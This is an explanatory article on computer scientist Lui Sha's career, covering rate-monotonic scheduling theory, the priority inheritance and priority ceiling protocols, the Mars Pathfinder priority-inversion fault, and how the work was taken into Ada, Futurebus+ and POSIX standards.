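# Lui Sha: a career from real-time scheduling at Carnegie Mellon to a chair at Illinois

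## Who is Lui Sha, and what problem did he start from?

Lui Sha is a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign who works on real-time systems, which are computers that must produce correct results by a deadline, such as those that steer an aircraft. He is best known for generalized rate-monotonic scheduling (GRMS), a theory that lets engineers calculate in advance whether all the programs on such a computer will finish on time. He developed it at Carnegie Mellon University with John Lehoczky and Ragunathan Rajkumar. In 2016 the three shared the Simon Ramo Medal of the IEEE, an international engineering society, as Moone reported in *Sha Receives Simon Ramo Medal* (2016). At Illinois, Sha has also worked on how to safely use control software that nobody can fully verify.

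### Degrees and posts

Sha earned an honors degree in electrical engineering from McGill University in Montreal in 1978, then a master's degree (1979) and a doctorate (1985) in electrical and computer engineering from Carnegie Mellon. These dates come from his curriculum vitae, the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign's *College of Engineering Biographical Data* (2020).

He stayed in Pittsburgh for another thirteen years, most of them at the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research center at Carnegie Mellon that the US Department of Defense funds to bring software methods into practice. Accounts differ on when he started there. His curriculum vitae lists him as a research associate in computer science from 1985 to 1987 and as a member of the technical staff at the SEI from 1988. His web biography, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Lui Sha*, lists him at the SEI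 from 1986 to 1998. Overlapping appointments would explain the difference, but neither document mentions any. He became a senior member of the technical staff in 1990 and reached the top level of that grade in 1995.

Illinois hired him as a full professor in the fall of 1998. It was his first professorship after a career spent entirely in research posts. He also became director of what is now the Cyber-Physical Systems Integration Lab, which studies software that senses and controls physical machinery. He continued to consult for the SEI until 2015. He later received the Donald B. Gillies Chair in Computer Science, which he still holds, according to the current faculty directory of the university's Siebel School of Computing and Data Science.

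### A thesis about shared data

Sha's doctoral thesis, *Modular Concurrency Control and Failure Recovery*, deals with a database problem rather than deadlines: many programs read and change the same data at once, on several linked computers, some of which may fail. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Lui R. Sha* names Lehoczky, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon, as his adviser. The Project relies partly on reader submissions, but the entry fits a progress report to the US Navy from the same year as the thesis. That report, *Research in Distributed Tactical Decision Making* (Jensen, Sha and colleagues, 1985), credits the research on concurrency control mainly to Sha and Lehoczky.

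The standard answer to the problem was serializability. A transaction is a set of reads and writes that belong together. Serializability requires that any interleaving of transactions give the same result as running them one at a time, in some order. Programmers like the rule because they can write or change one transaction without knowing anything about the others, but it makes transactions wait for one another. Other researchers had let more transactions run at once by using knowledge of what each one does, but then changing a single step could require rescheduling all the rest.

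Sha's theory preserves the independence without requiring a single global order. It divides the data into "atomic data sets", each with a consistency rule that a program can satisfy without regard to the other sets. It also divides each transaction into smaller ones, each of which must leave the data consistent and do its part of the job correctly. Only these smaller transactions have to be serializable, and only within each data set.

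Jensen and colleagues illustrate this with two stores, A and B, each holding one unit of a resource. A transaction called Get-A-and-B needs both units. Another, Get-A-or-B, tries to take both but keeps whatever it gets. Suppose Get-A-and-B takes the unit from A just as Get-A-or-B takes the unit from B. Get-A-and-B then finds B empty and puts its unit back, while Get-A-or-B keeps its unit. No serial order could produce that outcome, because whichever transaction ran first would have taken both units. Yet both transactions have behaved as their specifications allow, and neither store holds an impossible quantity.

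Sha and Lehoczky proved that for any correct rule that treats transactions independently, their family of rules contains one that permits at least as much concurrency. Recovering from a failure is harder, though, because other programs can see and use the result of each small transaction as soon as it is final, so the system can no longer cancel the whole operation. Once Get-A-and-B has taken its unit from A, it must either get the other from B or return what it took, and the programmer has to write that return step. Sha, Lehoczky and Jensen (1988) published the theory as *Modular concurrency control and failure recovery* in *IEEE Transactions on Computers*, having submitted a first part in 1985.

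### From transactions to deadlines

The third author of that paper, E. Douglas Jensen, led the Navy project. According to his *About Me* page, he had joined Carnegie Mellon's computer science and electrical engineering faculties from the manufacturer Honeywell, where he worked on missile defense and on computers for industrial control. The Navy contract began in August 1984. Sha, Lehoczky, Douglass Locke and Samuel Shipman were the investigators under Jensen, and Andre van Tilborg was the program manager. Van Tilborg later became a Defense Department official, and Sha quotes this former colleague's praise in his University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign curriculum vitae. Rajkumar was not yet on the team. He came to Carnegie Mellon after an engineering degree in India and also took his doctorate under Lehoczky, so Lehoczky linked the three men who would share the medal.

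This project turned Sha toward scheduling. Besides the transaction theory, he had worked with Lehoczky and Shipman on what a combat system should do when one of its processors fails. Their algorithms move the lost work to other processors while disturbing the work still running as little as possible. For example, if one of two radar scanning functions has failed, the algorithms heavily penalize interrupting the other, because losing both would leave the ship blind.

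Both lines of work ran into the problem of deciding how urgent a task arriving on a new processor, or a transaction waiting its turn, was compared with everything else there. Jensen and colleagues found that the operating systems of the day had "no run time mechanism to correctly assign a dispatching priority", so their plan for the following year put timing first. Consistent with this, Sha dates the start of his real-time research to around the mid-1980s in the talk abstract *Education and Research*.

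### Scheduling by hand

In a typical control computer, one processor repeats a handful of jobs, called tasks, forever. A task's period, T, is the interval between one release and the next, and its execution time, C, is the most processor time it needs in any run. In the simplest case the deadline is the end of the period, so each run must finish before the next is due. C/T is the share of the processor that the task needs, and the sum of these shares over all tasks is the utilization.

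In an invented example, one processor runs three tasks. A control task runs every 20 milliseconds and needs 6 milliseconds of processor time. A sensor task runs every 40 and needs 10, and a display task runs every 80 and needs 16. Utilization is 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75, so the processor is idle a quarter of the time.

Engineers commonly handled such a set with a cyclic executive, a timetable that they worked out by hand and built into the program. They cut time into equal frames, assigned code to each frame, and had a clock start the frames one after another. After the last frame the timetable began again. For the three tasks it might look like this:

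| | 0–20 ms | 20–40 ms | 40–60 ms | 60–80 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sensor | 10 | – | 10 | – |
| Display | – | 8 | – | 8 |
| Idle | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

With this method, anyone could read the timing off the page, and because each piece of code finished before the next one started, two pieces could not interfere with each other through shared data. But the display task needs 16 milliseconds and no frame has that much time free, so the programmer has already had to split the task in half, at a point set by the clock rather than by what the task does.

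Now suppose the sensor code grows from 10 milliseconds to 15. Together with the control task, it needs 21 milliseconds in a 20-millisecond frame. The processor is still idle an eighth of the time, but the timetable no longer works. Someone has to split the sensor code too, move the last part into the next frame, and make sure the display code there does not read half-updated values.

Changing a task's period is worse. If the original sensor task has to run every 30 milliseconds instead of every 40, the pattern repeats only after 240 milliseconds, and the engineer must draw up a new timetable three times as long. A simpler option is to run the task every 20 milliseconds, more often than necessary, but that raises utilization to exactly 1.00 and leaves no spare processor time for the next change.

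### The 1973 bound

An alternative to hand-built timetables had been in print for more than a decade. In January 1973 C. L. Liu, who had recently moved from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Illinois, and James Layland of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory published "Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment". The Cyber-Physical Systems Integration Lab, which C. L. Liu and Jane Liu founded and Sha later took over, traces modern real-time scheduling theory to this paper.

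Liu and Layland did away with the timetable. Each task gets a constant priority, and the processor always runs the ready task with the highest, interrupting any other. In rate-monotonic scheduling, the task with the shorter period gets the higher priority. They proved that this is the best possible choice of constant priorities for tasks of this kind: if any assignment meets all the deadlines, the rate-monotonic one does too. They also gave a test. A set of n independent periodic tasks will always meet its deadlines if

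C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₙ/Tₙ ≤ n(2^(1/n) − 1).

The right-hand side is 1 for a single task, 0.828 for two and 0.780 for three. As the number of tasks grows, it falls toward 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2.

The case of two tasks shows where these numbers come from. Suppose T₂ is longer than T₁ but less than twice as long, and both tasks are released at time zero, which is the worst moment for the slower one. The faster task runs at 0 and again at T₁. Set C₁ = T₂ − T₁, so that its second run ends exactly at T₂, and give the slower task all the remaining time, C₂ = 2T₁ − T₂. The processor is then busy continuously until T₂, and any increase in either execution time makes the slower task late. If r is T₂/T₁, the utilization is (r − 1) + (2/r − 1), which reaches its minimum of 0.828 when r is the square root of 2. Liu and Layland proved that no pair of tasks with utilization below that figure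 can miss a deadline. In the worst case for n tasks, each period is 2^(1/n) times the one before, and each task contributes 2^(1/n) − 1 to the utilization.

The three tasks in the example have a utilization of 0.75, below 0.780, so they will meet their deadlines in whatever order they start. Nobody has to split up the display code, because the processor interrupts it when the control or sensor task is due and resumes it afterwards. Even if all three tasks start together, the display task finishes after 38 of its 80 milliseconds. When a task changes, the engineer adds up the three fractions again and checks the new total against 0.780.

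That was attractive, but few real systems could use it. Jensen and colleagues mention the 1973 paper in a chapter on Locke's doctoral research, which concerned overloaded systems with several processors. They note that the paper assumes independent periodic tasks on one processor, with fixed, exactly known execution times and deadlines equal to the periods. They conclude that such cases are "much too unrealistic to be directly applicable to our problem". Sha and Lehoczky were investigators on the same report, and within a few years they were removing these conditions.

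One difficulty was that the bound guarantees tasks will meet their deadlines only when utilization is below it, and can't establish whether they will miss them above it. With the longer sensor code, utilization rises to 0.875 and the three tasks fail the test. Yet if all three start at the same time, the display task still finishes after 70 milliseconds, with 10 to spare. An engineer who relied on the bound would have rejected a working design or bought a faster processor unnecessarily. With many tasks, the guarantee could exclude nearly a third of the processor's capacity. Sha and his colleagues later supplied an exact test.

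Irregular work did not fit either. An alarm or an operator's command has no period, so there is no T to put into the sum. A designer could add a periodic task that checks for such events, but it would use processor time even when nothing had happened, and an event that just missed one check would wait for the next. The designer could instead handle events only when the processor was otherwise idle, but on a busy machine that could mean a long delay.

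Shared data was the most dangerous omission. Programs that share data, like the transactions in Sha's thesis, use locks to keep others out until an update is complete. Suppose the display task, which has the lowest priority, has locked data that the control task needs. The control task must wait, which is reasonable if the update is short. But the sensor task can interrupt the display task, because it has higher priority, and the control task then waits for the sensor task as well, although the two share nothing. With more tasks of intermediate priority, the wait could go on almost indefinitely. This is priority inversion, and Liu and Layland's sum has no term for it. Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky's remedy, priority inheritance, became their best-known result.

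## What did Sha and his Carnegie Mellon colleagues prove?

In papers from the late 1980s, Sha, Lehoczky and their co-authors removed two of the main limits on Liu and Layland's analysis. They found a test that determines whether a set of independent tasks will always meet its deadlines, even when processor use exceeds the 1973 bound. They also extended the analysis to tasks that share data, with locking rules that let an engineer calculate the longest possible delay in advance.

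### An exact test

The test comes from Lehoczky, Sha and Ding (1989), in *The Rate Monotonic Scheduling Algorithm*. Number the tasks from the shortest period to the longest, so that task 1 has the highest priority, and suppose that all of them come due together at time zero, which is the worst case. Before time t, task j comes due ⌈t/Tⱼ⌉ times, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Task i always meets its deadline if, and only if, there is some time t no later than that deadline at which

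C₁⌈t/T₁⌉ + C₂⌈t/T₂⌉ + … + Cᵢ⌈t/Tᵢ⌉ ≤ t.

The left side is all the work that task i and the tasks above it have requested before t. If that work takes no more than t, the processor has had time to do all of it, so task i has finished. The left side rises only when a task comes due, while t keeps growing, so it is enough to check the multiples of the periods of tasks 1 to i.

Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky (1990), in *Priority Inheritance Protocols*, work through an example with execution times of 40, 40 and 100 and periods of 100, 150 and 350. Utilization is 0.952, far above the 0.780 that Liu and Layland's bound allows for three tasks. Tasks 1 and 2 pass easily, since together they need only 80 units by time 100. For task 3 there are five times to check:

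| Time t | Work requested before t | Done by t? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 + 40 + 100 = 180 | No |
| 150 | 80 + 40 + 100 = 220 | No |
| 200 | 80 + 80 + 100 = 260 | No |
| 300 | 120 + 80 + 100 = 300 | Yes |
| 350 | 160 + 120 + 100 = 380 | No |

One success is enough because task 3 finishes at exactly 300, so the work that arrives between 300 and 350 cannot affect it. But there is no slack, so task 3 would miss its deadline if it needed one more unit.

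The control computer with the longer sensor code failed the 1973 bound, but it passes this test too, because its three tasks request 24 + 30 + 16 = 70 milliseconds of work in the first 80 milliseconds.

Lehoczky, Sha and Ding then studied how far the old bound typically falls below the utilization that task sets can reach without missing deadlines. They analyzed the breakdown utilization of randomly generated task sets, which is the level at which a set first misses a deadline as its execution times all grow by the same factor. As the number of tasks increases, the breakdown utilization approaches a value that depends only on the periods. For uniformly distributed tasks, Lehoczky and colleagues give 88% as a reasonable figure, compared with the guaranteed 69%.

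That is an average, and some kinds of task sets do much worse. Lehoczky and his co-authors found a case in which even the average falls to the 1973 bound. Suppose a very large number of small tasks have periods spread evenly between 1 and 2, with execution times unrelated to the periods. Before a time t in that range, a fraction t − 1 of the tasks has been requested twice and the rest once, so the total work requested is t times the work of running every task once. The processor can keep up only if running every task once takes no more than 1 unit of time. At that limit the utilization is the average of 1/T, where T is a task's period, which is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693. A designer therefore still has to run the exact test on the actual tasks.

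### Priority inversion

The exact test assumes that tasks never wait for one another's data, so it does not account for priority inversion. In the control computer with the longer sensor code, suppose the display task needs 2 milliseconds to update the data it shares with the control task. If the 15-millisecond sensor task interrupts that update while the control task is waiting, the control task gets the lock after 17 milliseconds instead of 2. It then needs another 6 milliseconds to run, so it finishes after 23 milliseconds and misses its 20-millisecond deadline, even though the task set passed the exact test.

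Butler Lampson and David Redell had already described this sequence of events in a paper they presented in December 1979 and published in February 1980. The paper was about Mesa, a Xerox programming language whose programs shared data through monitors, pieces of code that only one process could enter at a time. They proposed giving each monitor the priority of the most urgent process that ever enters it, and running any process inside the monitor at that priority. *Priority Inheritance Protocols* credits them with the first discussion of the problem.

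Another remedy is to forbid all interruptions while a task holds a lock. Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky considered this suitable only for very short updates, because a long one would delay every urgent task, including those that never use the data.

### Priority inheritance

Under their basic protocol, a task holding a lock takes over a more urgent task's priority only while it keeps that task waiting. In the example, the display task runs at the control task's priority as soon as the control task tries to acquire the lock. The sensor task can no longer interrupt the display task, so the control task waits 2 milliseconds and finishes after 8. However, the sensor task also has to wait for the display update, although it does not use the data. Inheritance also passes along a chain, so if the display task delays the sensor task, which delays the control task, the display task takes the control task's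 priority.

A critical section is the code that a task runs while holding a lock. Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky argued that under the basic protocol a task waits for at most one critical section of each lower-priority task, and at most once for each lock. With three lower-priority tasks and four locks, it waits for at most three critical sections. These limits assume that the programmer has prevented deadlock by other means, because inheritance alone does not prevent it.

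Deadlock can arise when two tasks both need locks A and B. The display task takes B. The control task interrupts it, takes A and then asks for B. The display task resumes at the control task's priority and asks for A. Each task now waits for the other, and raising priorities cannot help.

Even without deadlock, the delays can add up. Suppose the display task holds A, and the sensor task interrupts it and takes B. The control task then comes due and needs both locks, one after the other, so it has to wait for both tasks to finish their critical sections. With more tasks and locks, the wait can grow longer.

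### The priority ceiling protocol

The priority ceiling protocol prevents both problems by sometimes refusing a task a lock that is free. Each lock has a ceiling, which is the highest priority of any task that ever uses it. A task may take a lock only if its own priority is higher than the ceilings of all locks that other tasks currently hold. Otherwise it waits, and the task blocking it inherits its priority.

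In the deadlock example, the control task uses both A and B, so both ceilings equal its priority. When the display task holds B and the control task requests A, the system refuses the request because the control task's priority is not higher than B's ceiling. The display task takes A and later releases both locks, and then the control task proceeds. In the example of added delays, the display task holds A when the sensor task requests B, and the system refuses that request too. When the control task comes due, it waits only for A, because B is still free.

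The main theorem is that a task never waits for more than one critical section of a lower-priority task, however many tasks and locks there are. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a task H has to wait for two lower-priority tasks, X and Y. Both must already be in critical sections when H arrives, since otherwise H would interrupt them. Say Y took its lock first. X could then take a lock only because its priority was higher than the ceiling of every lock that Y held. But Y can delay H only if H's priority is no higher than one of those ceilings. X must therefore have a higher priority than H, which contradicts the assumption that its priority is lower.

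A similar argument rules out deadlock, so programmers can nest locks in any order, as long as each task releases them in reverse order and never asks for one it already holds. The theorem also assumes that a task does not pause partway through, for example to wait for a disk. A task that pauses n times may have to wait for up to n + 1 critical sections.

Under the protocol, a task may have to wait for a lock that no task is using, even when taking it would not lead to deadlock. Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky sketched two refinements that avoid some of these unnecessary waits, and noted that the simpler one does not improve the worst case. The protocol also requires the designer to know beforehand which tasks use which locks.

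### Adding the delay to the test

Because a task waits for at most one critical section, a single number covers the delay. For task i this number is Bᵢ, the length of the longest critical section, in any lower-priority task, whose lock has a ceiling at or above task i's priority. The lowest-priority task has nothing below it, so its B is zero. Liu and Layland's test then becomes a separate condition for each task:

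C₁/T₁ + … + Cᵢ/Tᵢ + Bᵢ/Tᵢ ≤ i(2^(1/i) − 1).

This works because a task that runs for Cᵢ and waits for Bᵢ finishes no later than one that runs for Cᵢ + Bᵢ. The exact test likewise adds Bᵢ to the work on the left side.

In the example with periods of 100, 150 and 350, suppose task 1 may have to wait 20 units for task 2, and task 2 may have to wait 30 units for task 3. Task 1 needs 40 + 20 = 60 units by time 100, so it passes. Task 2 needs 80 + 30 = 110 units by time 100, so it fails there, but it needs 120 + 30 = 150 units by time 150 and passes. Task 3 never waits for a lower-priority task, so it still finishes at 300. The tasks can therefore use their locks and meet every deadline, though any further delay to task 2 or task 3 could make it miss its deadline.

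When the test includes the delays, passing it still guarantees that the tasks meet their deadlines, but failing it no longer proves that a task will miss one. This is because Bᵢ is the worst-case delay, and the tasks may never come due in the order that produces it.

### Mars Pathfinder

The Pathfinder spacecraft landed on Mars on July 4, 1997. A few days after it began gathering weather data, its computer started resetting itself. Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, described the fault in *What really happened on Mars?* (December 1997).

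The computer exchanged data with its instruments over a shared connection, the bus, in a cycle that repeated eight times a second. A task called bc_sched set up the traffic for the next cycle, and one called bc_dist passed on the data that had arrived. Among the application tasks, bc_sched had the highest priority and bc_dist the third highest. The weather instrument's task, ASI/MET, had a much lower priority. Each time bc_sched started, it checked that bc_dist had finished, and if not, it reset the computer.

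Most tasks read their data from double-buffered memory, in which one copy stays readable while the next is being written. ASI/MET instead received its data through a pipe, a message channel provided by the operating system, VxWorks. VxWorks used a lock to protect an internal list of the channels that tasks were waiting on. ASI/MET was holding this lock when medium-priority tasks interrupted it. Then bc_dist tried to send new data to ASI/MET and had to wait for the lock while the medium-priority tasks kept running. bc_dist had still not finished when bc_sched started, so the computer reset.

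A reset postponed the rest of that day's activities to the next day but did not destroy data the spacecraft had already collected. To find the cause, the team repeated the same activities on Earth with a tool that recorded what the software was doing. They reproduced the failure in less than 18 hours, and the recording made the inversion obvious.

VxWorks already supported priority inheritance on such locks, but its maker, Wind River, had left the option off in this case for speed. The team turned it on by changing a global setting. Because the setting affected every lock of the same kind, they asked Wind River about side effects and tested the whole system before sending the change to Mars. The fix, which used basic priority inheritance without priority ceilings, stopped the resets.

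Reeves's team had seen the fault before landing but could not reproduce it, and gave it low priority because the spacecraft could recover from resets. Other locks in the flight software had priority inheritance switched on, but Reeves writes that the team "just missed" this one.

### Applause and a correction

The story spread through a talk by David Wilner, Wind River's chief technical officer, at the IEEE Real-Time Systems Symposium in December 1997. Jones (1997) reported in an email, *What really happened on Mars?*, that Wilner called some people from Carnegie Mellon the real heroes. Wilner said they were the first to identify priority inversion and propose the solution, but he could not remember their names. Sha, Lehoczky and Rajkumar were in the room. The program chair encouraged them to stand, and the audience cheered.

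Parts of Wilner's talk were wrong. According to Jones's summary, an engineer had decided against priority inheritance to save time, and the team later switched it on by running a short program on the spacecraft. Reeves denied both claims. He had briefed Wilner without his notes, and he apologized for getting it wrong.

Wilner also gave the three men too much credit. Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out in *Re: What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder* (1998) that Lampson and Redell had published both the problem and a protocol for it a decade before the 1990 paper. He described their protocol as almost, but not exactly, what Sha and his colleagues studied, and noted that it came without any quantitative analysis. He compared Lampson and Redell to the Vikings, who reached America before Columbus; after Columbus, he wrote, "it stayed discovered." Sha, Rajkumar and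 Lehoczky's own contribution was to define inheritance as a general protocol, devise the ceiling rule and give engineers a way to calculate the delay.

### The case against inheritance

Victor Yodaiken's company, Finite State Machine Labs, made RTLinux, a real-time version of Linux whose core deliberately omitted priority inheritance. In *Against priority inheritance*, Yodaiken (2004) argued that programmers use inheritance as a substitute for working out how their tasks interact. With nested locks, an urgent task may have to wait for a whole chain of critical sections, and adding one apparently unrelated task can lengthen the chain. Inheritance also requires a single owner whose priority the system can raise. A task waiting for data from a pipe may be waiting for any of several writers, and the system often cannot determine which one. For a short update, switching between tasks and changing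 their priorities can take longer than forbidding interruptions.

He preferred to remove the conflict. A designer can make the shared operation too short to interrupt, give the tasks separate buffers, or have one task handle all requests in priority order. The Pathfinder fault gives some support to this view, because it arose in the only task that did not get its bus data from double-buffered memory.

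Doug Locke, who had worked with Sha on the Navy project, answered an earlier version of the paper. By then he was a vice president at TimeSys, which sold a rival real-time Linux with inheritance. In *Priority Inheritance*, Locke (2002) accepted most of the technical points but rejected the conclusion. Inheritance can be built to add no overhead when no two tasks want the same lock, which is the usual case. Locke also thought that fully analyzing every lock was not worth the effort in systems where only a few parts are critical. In a TimeSys test on a heavily loaded computer, turning on inheritance in the kernel cut the largest timing error of a periodic task from 76,492 microseconds to 52. The test shows how much damage uncontrolled inversion can do, but it did not compare inheritance with the redesigns Yodaiken recommended.

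The ceiling protocol addresses the complaint about chains, but Locke acknowledged that it was demanding to implement and that no commercial operating system offered it. Those systems offered a simpler version, in which a task's priority rises to the lock's ceiling as soon as it takes the lock. This is close to what Lampson and Redell had proposed, and Yodaiken agreed that their method works reliably. It requires designers to find out which tasks use each lock, but Yodaiken thought they should do that anyway. He and Locke therefore differed mainly over whether a designer may skip that analysis.

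The argument continued among Linux developers. Yodaiken (2005) approvingly quoted Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux: "Friends don't let friends use priority inheritance." Yodaiken (2006) also quoted a defense by Paul McKenney. McKenney wrote that inheritance worked reasonably well for locks with one holder at a time and was a major part of a patch that made Linux more suitable for real-time work. He conceded that a carefully hand-crafted design would respond faster, but said that inheritance was simple for its users.

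Yodaiken had also found an error in the 1990 paper. Under its rules, a task that releases a lock returns to the priority it had when it took that lock. Suppose the display task takes A and then B, and the control task starts waiting for A. The display task inherits the control task's priority. When it releases B, it falls back to its low priority, although it still holds A. The sensor task can then interrupt it, and the inversion returns. Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky had noted in a footnote that the priority might drop while the task still held another lock, but they did not see that this broke their result.

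Zhang, Urban and Wu (2012), in *Priority Inheritance Protocol Proved Correct*, confirmed that the error invalidates both of the paper's limits on waiting under the basic protocol. To correct it, a task that releases a lock must run at the highest priority among the tasks it still blocks. Zhang and colleagues used Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove the corrected protocol sound. In their version, the only tasks that can delay the most urgent task are those that already held a lock, or were waiting for one, when it became the most urgent.

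## How did the theory enter standards and large programs, and how was it honored?

In 1987 Sha and John Goodenough founded a project at the SEI to turn rate-monotonic theory into a method that working engineers would use. Goodenough led it. *Technology Transition Push* (Fowler and Levine, 1993) traces the project's activities through mid-1993. Fowler and Levine also worked at the SEI, relied mainly on the project's own reports, and chose the project because colleagues considered it a success. Their study is therefore better evidence of what the team did than of how much difference the project made.

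### Getting engineers to use it

IBM, which had brought a scheduling problem to Carnegie Mellon in 1982, used the theory in its work on BSY-1, a Navy submarine combat system. Engineers elsewhere told Goodenough that the idea was great but that their operating systems did not support it.

Sha recruited engineers on loan from IBM and the Naval Weapons Center to point out where the method would fail in practice and to take it back to their employers. One of them doubted that Ada, the Defense Department's programming language, could work for real-time systems at all, and often played devil's advocate. Work with IBM made up about a quarter of the project's activities in 1988 and 1989. Goodenough said the project chose this deliberately, because working with a large company gave the method credibility. A tutorial at an Ada conference in 1989 drew an estimated 220 people, when about 40 was normal.

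The project's original name, Real-Time Scheduling in Ada, was an obstacle because it suggested that the theory depended on the language, so the team renamed it Rate Monotonic Analysis for Real-Time Systems. By then they had also found that the mathematics could diagnose systems not designed with it in mind. The Software Engineering Institute's *BSY-1 Case Study* describes a trainer for the submarine system that did not use rate-monotonic scheduling. The analysis still identified the trainer's problem and showed that the "obvious" solutions would not have helped.

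Inside the SEI, the team had trouble getting management to release specialists in areas such as training and marketing. It also left software tools to commercial vendors, who were slow to produce any. Members later thought they could have approached trainers and toolmakers earlier. When the project closed at the end of 1992, two companies had agreed to teach the method and a handbook was nearly ready, but Fowler and Levine described widespread use as still to come. In May 1994 a research workshop still held a panel called "If Scheduling Is So Important, Why Aren't Folks Beating a Path to Our Door?", according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Proceedings 11th IEEE Workshop on Real-Time Operating Systems and Software* (1994).

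### Working around Ada's rules

Ada had tasks built into the language, and they cooperated through a rendezvous. A client task called an "entry" of a server task and waited while the server ran the code for that entry. If only the server could access some shared data, the rendezvous worked like a lock on that data.

Several of Ada's rules led to priority inversion. Callers of an entry queued in order of arrival, so an urgent task could wait behind less urgent ones. If calls were waiting at several entries, the server could choose among them arbitrarily. The server's priority also did not rise when a more urgent client called it. Borger and Rajkumar (1989) point out in *Implementing Priority Inheritance Algorithms in an Ada Runtime System* that medium-priority tasks could therefore interrupt the server while that client waited. Giving the server the highest priority in the system would prevent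 this, but its work for unimportant clients would then interrupt urgent tasks that never use it.

Goodenough and Sha (1988), in *The Priority Ceiling Protocol*, solved the problem by applying the ceiling protocol to Ada, treating each server as a lock and each entry as a critical section. For the theory to apply, programmers had to write each server as an endless loop that accepted one call at a time, without extra conditions on which ones. Clients could not make calls that gave up if the server was busy or took too long. At most one call could then be waiting at a server, so the order of the queue and the server's arbitrary choice no longer mattered, and Ada's rules on both could stay as they were.

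However, the protocol also had to change a server's priority while the program ran, and an Ada programmer could give a task only a fixed priority. Goodenough and Sha found a way around this in another 1988 report. Ada did not require the programmer to give a server a priority, and did not specify how to schedule a task without one. The runtime system, the support code that schedules an Ada program's tasks, could therefore raise and lower the server's priority and still comply with the standard.

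Borger and Rajkumar worked out the changes an existing runtime system would need and found them few and fairly easy. Verdix, a compiler company that had given the SEI team its source code to experiment with, added the scheduling algorithms to its product. Meanwhile, Goodenough took the broader interpretation of the rules to the committee that maintained the language.

He was later a key contributor to the revision of Ada, which produced the Ada 95 standard and made the workaround unnecessary. Ada 95 introduced protected objects, which guard shared data without a server task. Its optional real-time annex requires at least 30 ordinary priority levels and supports priority-ordered queues. The annex also includes ceiling locking, the simpler form of the ceiling protocol that commercial operating systems offered.

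### Futurebus+ and POSIX

Futurebus+ was an IEEE standard for a backplane bus, the shared connection through which a computer's circuit boards exchange data. Boards compete for a bus much as tasks compete for a processor, so urgent requests need a way to go ahead of others.

A bus with too few priority levels cannot always provide this. Zalewski (1995), in *What Every Engineer Needs To Know About Rate-Monotonic Scheduling*, gives an example with three tasks that need 2, 6 and 3 units of time and have deadlines of 10, 20 and 6. There are only two levels, and the first task has the high one while the others share the low one. If the third task arrives just after the other two, it waits 8 units and misses its deadline. Lehoczky and Sha had studied how to group requests on such a bus in 1986.

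The SEI team began working with the Futurebus+ group in 1988. By 1990 the standard's design manual had a chapter on building real-time systems with rate-monotonic analysis. Few manufacturers adopted Futurebus+, so it had little direct effect on later computers. In related work on Navy networks, the team found a serious priority inversion in IEEE 802.5, a standard for local networks.

POSIX, a family of IEEE standards for the services that operating systems offer to programs, lasted much longer. The SEI team wanted it to include the features that the analysis assumes, and in 1991 the POSIX real-time working group took in proposals on priority inheritance. The real-time extension of 1993 requires at least 32 priority levels for its fixed-priority scheduling policy and provides for waking the highest-priority task waiting at a semaphore, a kind of lock. A 1995 extension added priority inheritance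 and the simpler ceiling protocol as options, so an operating system could conform to POSIX without offering either.

The University of Illinois credits Sha with leading a comprehensive revision of IEEE real-time standards, and one of its announcements says his work "transformed" them. Fowler and Levine list narrower roles for him, leading work on P896.3, one of the Futurebus+ standards, and taking part in a Navy working group on integrating real-time systems. His theory influenced POSIX, but for that standard they name his SEI colleagues Ted Baker, Michael González Harbour and Craig Meyers, not Sha.

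### Objections and a rival method

Zalewski, who had helped design another bus standard, thought the theory's general results also applied to buses but doubted its main rule. A board must finish a transfer once it has started, so an urgent request cannot interrupt it. He knew of no bus whose designers had explicitly given higher priority to the boards that made requests more often.

Zalewski also thought the theory put too much weight on utilization. If deadlines fall well before the end of the period, even a lightly loaded processor can miss them. He preferred deadline-monotonic scheduling, which gives higher priority to tasks with shorter deadlines. To check a design, the engineer calculates each task's response time, the longest it can take to finish after it becomes ready to run.

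His example has execution times of 45, 50 and 80 and periods of 135, 150 and 360. The calculation of the third task's response time starts with 175, the time needed to run each task once. In 175 units the first two tasks each come due twice, so the total work is 90 + 100 + 80 = 270. In 270 units they still come due only twice, so the calculation stops there. The third task finishes by 270, before its deadline of 360.

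Zalewski went too far, though, when he wrote that schedulability under this method does not necessarily depend on how priorities are assigned. Another of his examples shows that it does. The most important of three tasks needs 6 units by time 10, and the others need 2 units each, by times 5 and 4. Both of the others are late if the important task runs first, but all three are on time if it runs last, finishing at 2, 4 and 10.

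The SEI had already adopted much of what he recommended. *Guaranteeing Real-Time Performance Using Rate Monotonic Analysis* (Obenza, 1994) taught the same response-time calculation and covered deadlines before the end of the period. Obenza presented the theory mainly as a way to analyze systems, whatever scheduling method they used. His calculation counts code that cannot be interrupted as blocking, the same term that covers waiting for a lock, and an uninterruptible bus transfer can be treated the same way.

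A more fundamental alternative was earliest-deadline-first scheduling, which Zalewski mentioned but did not discuss. The processor always runs the ready task with the nearest deadline, so priorities change as the program runs. Liu and Layland had proved in their 1973 paper that this method meets every deadline of independent periodic tasks if utilization is at most 1.

Suppose one task needs 10 milliseconds every 20 and another needs 14 every 30, for a utilization of 0.967. Under rate-monotonic scheduling, the faster task runs from 0 to 10 and again from 20 to 30, so the slower task gets only 10 of its 14 milliseconds before its deadline at 30. Under earliest-deadline-first, the slower task keeps the processor at time 20 because its deadline is 30 and the faster task's is 40. The slower task finishes at 24 and the faster task at 34, so both meet their deadlines.

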